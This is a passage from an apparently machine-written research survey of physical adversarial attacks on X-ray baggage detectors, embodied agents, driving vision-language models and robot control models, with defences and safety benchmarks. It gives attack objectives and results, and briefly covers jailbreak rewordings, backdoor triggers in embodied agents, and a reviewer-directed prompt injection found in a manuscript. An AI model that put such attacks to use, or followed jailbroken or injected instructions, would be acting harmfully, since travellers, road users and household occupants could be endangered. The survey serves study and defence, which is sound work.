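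The third defence was a separate classifier that tries to recognise scans containing adversarial objects. The researchers trained it on objects from an older method, MeshAdv, and tested it on *X-Adv*. Its accuracy was only 57–63% on OPIXray and 75–77% on HiXray, and they conclude that it fails to generalise. However, they also report an AUC, the probability that the classifier gives a random attacked scan a higher score than a random clean one, of between 96% and 99%. This suggests that the main fault was probably the cut-off between "clean" and "attacked", which is easier to fix than a classifier that can't tell them apart. The objects in this test targeted DOAM, though, and an attacker who knew about the classifier could try to fool both models.

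The researchers released XAD, a dataset of 5,587 scans from a real X-ray machine, to help others develop defences. The 4,537 training images are all clean. For the test set, they packed 210 arrangements of items and scanned each one five times, once clean and then with four increasing amounts of adversarial metal, which gave 840 adversarial images. DOAM's score fell from 91.74 on the clean scans to 72.98 at the first level of metal and 27.50 at the fourth. The dataset covers only four kinds of blade. Its test set also has no scans with ordinary metal objects added, so it can't be used to separate the effect of the optimised shapes from that of extra clutter.

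Liu and colleagues also shared their results and defences with two companies that provide X-ray inspection services and with an airport user.

### Later work on X-ray detection

Several later papers address problems that overlap with those in *X-Adv*. *STING-BEE* (2025) presents a vision-language model for luggage scans, trained partly on deliberately concealed items. Concealment is a more familiar threat, in which the smuggler hides the item rather than exploiting a quirk of the detector. *Dual-view X-ray Detection* (2025) adds a second view of each bag and reports improvements of up to 24.7% for umbrellas, a difficult category. A second view might also hinder an attack like *X-Adv*, because an object designed to mislead from one direction has a different outline from another. *MIX-based Foreground and Background Patch Augmentation Guided by Physics and Material Properties* creates extra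 training images by varying material and thickness in physically realistic ways, a more careful version of the idea behind the random patches. Liu has also worked on building detectors and co-authored a 2025 benchmark for X-ray inspection.

*CRaFT-XDet* responds to *X-Adv* more directly. Hossain and colleagues cite the attack as evidence that detectors need to withstand realistic physical changes, and they train their detector on images with added blur, noise and masked areas. It scored 93.89 on the dataset used for training, and 88.51 and 81.72 on two others without retraining. These scores show how well it works on unfamiliar scanners and luggage, but they report no test with adversarial objects. Their manuscript also contains a line asking for only minor comments from any reviewer who uploads it to ChatGPT, which is a reason to treat its claims with caution.

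## Robots and driving systems that act on what they see

An embodied agent sees the same objects from many positions before it acts, so an attack on it has to keep working as its view changes. In *Spatiotemporal Attacks for Embodied Agents* (2020), Liu and colleagues tried such an attack in simulated houses by changing the textures of furniture and other objects. The agent starts in a random place, receives a question such as "What room is the chessboard located in?", walks towards the object and answers.

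### Choosing the views and objects to alter

The agent bases its answer on its recent views, and some of these matter more than others. The method gives each view $t$ a weight:

$$w_t = \max\Big(0, \; \sum_n \frac{1}{uv} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial P(y \mid H)}{\partial Z^n_{i,j}}\Big)$$

$P(y \mid H)$ is the probability that the agent assigns to the correct answer $y$ after seeing the views $H$. $Z^n$ is the $n$-th feature map that the agent's network computes from view $t$, and $u \times v$ is its size. As in DAS, gradients show what supports the correct answer, but here they weight whole views instead of locations within one image.

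The method keeps the three views with the highest weights and alters the objects visible in them. The change to the texture $\phi_m$ of object $m$ depends on

$$\Delta\phi_m = \sum_{k=1}^{3} \mathbb{1}(x_m \in S_k) \; \bar{w}_k \; \nabla_{\phi_m} L_{adv}$$

Here $S_k$ is one of the three views, $\bar{w}_k$ is its normalised weight, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the object appears in that view and 0 otherwise. $L_{adv}$ is the agent's confidence in the right answer, which the method lowers. An object in two influential views receives a contribution from both. The method gets its gradients from a differentiable renderer and averages over five viewpoints around each object. No pixel in a rendered frame may change by more than 32 on the 0–255 scale.

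Altering the surroundings matters most when the agent relies on them. For questions about where an object is or what is on it, accuracy fell to 28.51% when the attack covered only one object and to 4.67% when it covered all the objects in view. For questions about colour, accuracy fell to 9.88% and 3.56%, a smaller difference, because the agent has to look at an object to name its colour but can recognise a living room by its sofa.

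### Results in simulated houses

Liu and colleagues compared their method with two attacks designed for static 3D scenes, MeshAdv and a method by Zeng and colleagues. The table shows how often the agent answered correctly when it started 10, 30 or 50 steps from the object:

| Condition | 10 steps | 30 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered house | 50.23% | 44.19% | 39.94% |
| Zeng and colleagues | 17.15% | 16.38% | 14.32% |
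| MeshAdv | 16.07% | 15.34% | 13.11% |
| Spatiotemporal attack | 6.17% | 4.26% | 3.42% |

The static attacks alone cause most of the loss, so the weighting of past views accounts for only about 10 of the 36 to 44 points lost. The altered houses also kept misleading the agent when the researchers changed the question or the starting point. Its accuracy in these tests was between 7% and 11%, which is better evidence that the textures work across many views. Three other agents, which the researchers had not used to design the textures, scored between 4% and 9%. But each of them differs from the agent used for the design mainly in its memory or its visual network, so this result only shows that the attack transfers between similar agents.

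A second version of the attack is designed to make the agent stop walking too early. It cut the agent's average progress towards the object by about 95% when the agent started 50 steps away.

The textures worked less well under a second renderer, the one the simulated houses normally use. Liu and colleagues attribute this to differences between the renderers and to image compression when the textures were transferred. A real camera would differ from the first renderer much more than the second renderer does. The experiments used no real robot. The researchers left that to future work, suggesting projection or 3D printing.

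They also trained an agent on altered houses and then designed new attacks against it. On 110 questions, the training raised accuracy under attack from 5.67% to 23.56%. An agent without this training scored only 22.14% on the same questions under ordinary random noise, which suggests that it coped badly with disturbances of any kind.

### Camouflage against driving models that answer in words

Vision-language models for driving are hard to attack with camouflage like DAS because they output sentences instead of a single label. A texture designed to cause a wrong answer to one question may not affect the answer to another.

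Kong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, therefore attack an earlier stage. Before the model produces any words, an encoder turns the image into numerical features, and a second component, the projector, converts them into a form that the language model can use. Every answer depends on these features. The attack paints a whole car and lowers

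$$L_d = \sum_l \frac{\alpha_l}{|Z_l|} \sum_{i \in Z_l} \cos\big(F_l(X)_i, \, F_l(X_{adv})_i\big)$$

$F_l(X)$ and $F_l(X_{adv})$ are the model's features at layer $l$ for the car in its normal paint and in camouflage. $Z_l$ contains the features that already differ most, and $\alpha_l$ weights each layer. The cosine is 1 when two features point in the same direction and falls as they diverge, so minimizing the sum makes the camouflaged car's features differ as much as possible from those of the normal car.

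The researchers tested the camouflage on Dolphins, a vision-language model for driving, in the CARLA simulator. It succeeded in 78% of planning tasks, 56% of prediction tasks and 28% of perception tasks, an average of 54%. The best rival attack averaged 24%. DAS succeeded in 36% of planning tasks, 16% of prediction tasks and 5% of perception tasks. A random texture changed the wording of the answers but never succeeded, so the attack's success depends on the optimised pattern.

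The comparison with rival attacks is less informative, because those attacks were designed to mislead classifiers and detectors. Kong and colleagues also acknowledge that their attack works mainly in white-box settings. It weakened as the distance grew from 5 to 10 metres and as the camera's angle became shallower. The shallowest angle tested was 22.5 degrees, but a camera in a following car looks almost level at the vehicle ahead, so the attack is weakest from the angle that matters most for driving.

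### From a missed sign to a traffic violation

Even a reliable attack on a detector may not change what a car does. A driving system combines detections over time, plans a path and controls the brakes, and any of these stages can make up for an error. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) at the University of California, Irvine, measured this effect for stop signs. They printed full-size signs carrying attacks designed by other groups, filmed them at distances from 45 metres down to 4, and fed the measured detection rates into a simulated car with tracking, planning and control software.

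The attacks hid the sign from the detector in up to 71.2% of cases, but the simulated car never ran a stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 miles per hour. Most of the successes came when the sign was still far away. At 30 miles per hour the car needs about 15 metres to brake, and under one of the attacks the detector still found the sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres. The tracking software had registered the sign by the time the car needed to brake.

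This result does not show that cars are safe from such attacks. When the Irvine researchers redesigned the attacks around the distances at which a car must decide to brake, violations rose from zero to about 70% of runs on average. An existing attack that hides a pedestrian with a printed T-shirt caused collisions in about 47% of simulated runs without any redesign. Whether a perception error causes a driving error depends on when it occurs and how long it lasts.

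Commercial cars are a harder, black-box target. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues in the Irvine group tested several published attacks on four popular car models. Of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, 28 failed completely and two worked every time. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the papers that introduced the attacks.

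One likely reason is that commercial systems keep a detected sign in memory until the car has passed it. To hide a sign, an attack must therefore succeed at every moment when the system could detect it. If there were 20 such moments and the attack had an independent 90% chance of success at each, it would hide the sign throughout with a probability of $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%. Memory helps an attack that uses a fake sign, because the system needs to detect the sign only once. With an independent 10% chance at each of the 20 moments, this attack would succeed with a probability of $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or about 88%.

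None of these tests included an attack by Liu's group, but the same objection applies to the group's painted cars, because the studies of DAS measured only whether models recognised the car.

### Testing the whole driving loop

Two platforms from Liu's group can test this in a closed loop, where the system's decision moves the vehicle and so changes the next image the system receives. *MetAdv* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a platform with three layers, which set up attacks, run them in CARLA and pass commands to real vehicles. The platform includes 10 physical attacks, among them DAS, and supports vehicles from small laboratory robots to cars by Tesla, Xiaomi and XPeng. It can also record a human driver's brain activity, eye movements and decisions to take over. The paper is a short demonstration and reports no attack results, so it does not yet answer the objection.

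*Bench2ADVLM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025), on which Liu is the corresponding author, tests four vision-language driving models on 220 simulated routes. Because these models produce text, the researchers use a second, general-purpose model to translate each answer into values for steering, throttle and brake. The best combination of driving model and translator completed only 12.99% of routes without a violation. The researchers then generated 220 dangerous traffic situations, and the same combination completed 9.87% without a violation. These situations do not include altered textures, so they do not test camouflage.

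The low scores are partly due to the translation. With no attacker present, Dolphins, the target of the camouflage attack, completed between 2.73% and 10.00% of ordinary routes, depending on which general-purpose model translated its answers and how. Changing the answers of a model that drives this poorly shows a weakness in how it processes images, but it can't show how many accidents the camouflage would cause in a system that drives well.

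Zhang and colleagues also ran the models on two small wheeled robots in a miniature road layout. Each robot carried out a command for half a second, took a new picture and waited for the next command. On simple lane-following routes, the best model averaged 82% on one robot and 86% on the other, while Dolphins averaged 34% and 30%. The researchers note that these tests don't capture the complexity of commercial self-driving vehicles.

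### From altered objects to harmful instructions

When a language model plans a robot's actions, an attacker can try to influence the plan instead of the scene, and the robot may do harm even if it recognises every object correctly. *Compromising Embodied Agents with Contextual Backdoor Attacks* (2024), published in a journal in 2025 with Liu as first author, reports that hidden triggers can make such agents act on the wrong objects. *BadRobot* (2024), published at a conference in 2025, reports that people can get robots controlled by language models to carry out harmful requests.

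*AGENTSAFE* (Liu, Ying and colleagues, 2025) measures this kind of failure with a benchmark built in AI2-THOR, a household simulator. The benchmark has 45 scenes and 1,350 hazardous tasks that threaten a person, the surroundings or the robot itself, such as poisoning a drink, setting fire to curtains or crashing into a wall. The researchers also reworded each task with six jailbreak methods, which try to get around a model's safety training, to produce 8,100 further instructions.

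The benchmark scores perception, planning and action separately. For perception, it measures the share of relevant objects that the agent identifies. For planning, it uses GPT-4 to judge how often the agent refuses and how often it produces a complete plan. These two rates need not add up to 100%, because some answers are neither. For action, it measures how often the simulator can carry out the plan. The separate scores distinguish a robot that refuses to poison a drink from one that fails because it cannot find the cup.

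Liu and colleagues tested five models and found that they frequently failed to refuse. In its summary of the benchmark's results, *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that even models with strong perception refused almost nothing. In SafeAgentBench, a benchmark built by other researchers, the most cautious of eight agents refused only 10% of explicitly hazardous tasks, according to *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026). Better vision would not fix this, since the agents already see well enough to plan harmful actions.

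Some of the older methods still apply. *AGENTSAFE* gives the same instructions to several models, including commercial ones with hidden internals, much as a transfer test shows one patch to several classifiers. But the definition of an error has changed. A classifier is wrong when its label doesn't match the object, while judging a plan requires researchers to decide which harms are unacceptable.

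*VAGUEBENCH* (Qu, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark paper with Liu as corresponding author, tests whether agents can follow ordinary household instructions after details are removed, without any attacker involved. For example, it shortens "heat up the bread with the microwave" to "heat the bread". Across 1,303 pairs of instructions and six agents, the shorter versions lowered the task success rate by 19.65% in relative terms and raised the share of empty plans by 54.10%. Qu and colleagues report that the problem also occurs on real robots.

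Human annotators confirmed that each short instruction kept the core of the task, but some of the omitted details narrow the choice of action, since bread can also be heated in a toaster. The agents ran on models such as GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL, which are well behind current ones, so the size of the effect may have changed.

### Checking each action before the robot takes it

The group has also worked on a defence. *RoboSafe* (2025), which lists Liu as ninth of ten authors, presents a safeguard that runs alongside a robot's planning model. It needs no access to the model's internals. Before each action $a_t$, it carries out two checks and intervenes if either finds a risk:

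$$L^f(a_t \mid o_t, M^L) \;\lor\; L^b(a_t \mid \Psi_t, M^S)$$

The symbol $\lor$ means "or", and each check returns 1 for a risk and 0 otherwise. The forward check $L^f$ looks for dangers in the current situation $o_t$. For instance, turning on a microwave is normally harmless but is dangerous with a metal fork inside. A vision-language model lists the visible objects, retrieves similar cases from a long-term memory $M^L$ and writes a short test that the computer can run. If the test finds a danger, the safeguard blocks the action.

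The backward check searches a record of the robot's recent actions for dangers that develop over several steps. Its rules take three forms: one action must come before another, follow another within a set number of steps, or follow another immediately. For example, if the robot has turned on a stove and not turned it off in time, the safeguard inserts a step to turn it off and then lets the robot return to its task.

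In simulations with three kinds of agent, *RoboSafe* reduced risky outcomes by 36.8% compared with leading alternatives and had little effect on ordinary tasks. The researchers also tried it on a physical robot arm. The simulated comparison may somewhat favour *RoboSafe*, because its memory starts with cases based on one part of SafeAgentBench and the researchers reserved another part for testing. A robot in an unfamiliar workplace would start with less relevant examples.

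The forward check also depends on the safeguard's vision. If an altered texture hid the fork from the model that lists the objects, the test for metal in the microwave would miss the hazard. The paper deals with hazardous instructions rather than altered objects, so any safeguard of this kind still faces the older problem of altered objects fooling vision models.

### Patches against robot control models

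Altered objects matter again for vision-language-action models, which turn a camera image and an instruction directly into movements. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, describes how errors in perception can spread to reasoning, planning and action. The stop-sign experiments show that a separate tracker or planner can interrupt this spread, but vision-language-action models have neither.

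Researchers outside Liu's group have tested printed-style patches on these models in simulation. A 2024 attack made OpenVLA, an open model for robot arms, move incorrectly, but designing the patch required full access to the model. *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Koh and colleagues, 2025) describes a patch that requires access only to the encoders. Like the camouflage against Dolphins, this patch pushes the image's features away from their normal values, and it also disrupts the match between the image and the instruction.

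The patch substantially increased failures on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for robot arms, and OpenVLA was the most vulnerable of the models tested. The attack does not depend on a particular robot, but the attacker needs the encoder's weights, so it is not fully black-box. This requirement is less of an obstacle when developers build on publicly available encoders, as many do. Xu and colleagues also retrained OpenVLA's visual encoder to give similar features with and without a patch, which made the model more resistant to their own attack and to the earlier ones from 2024.
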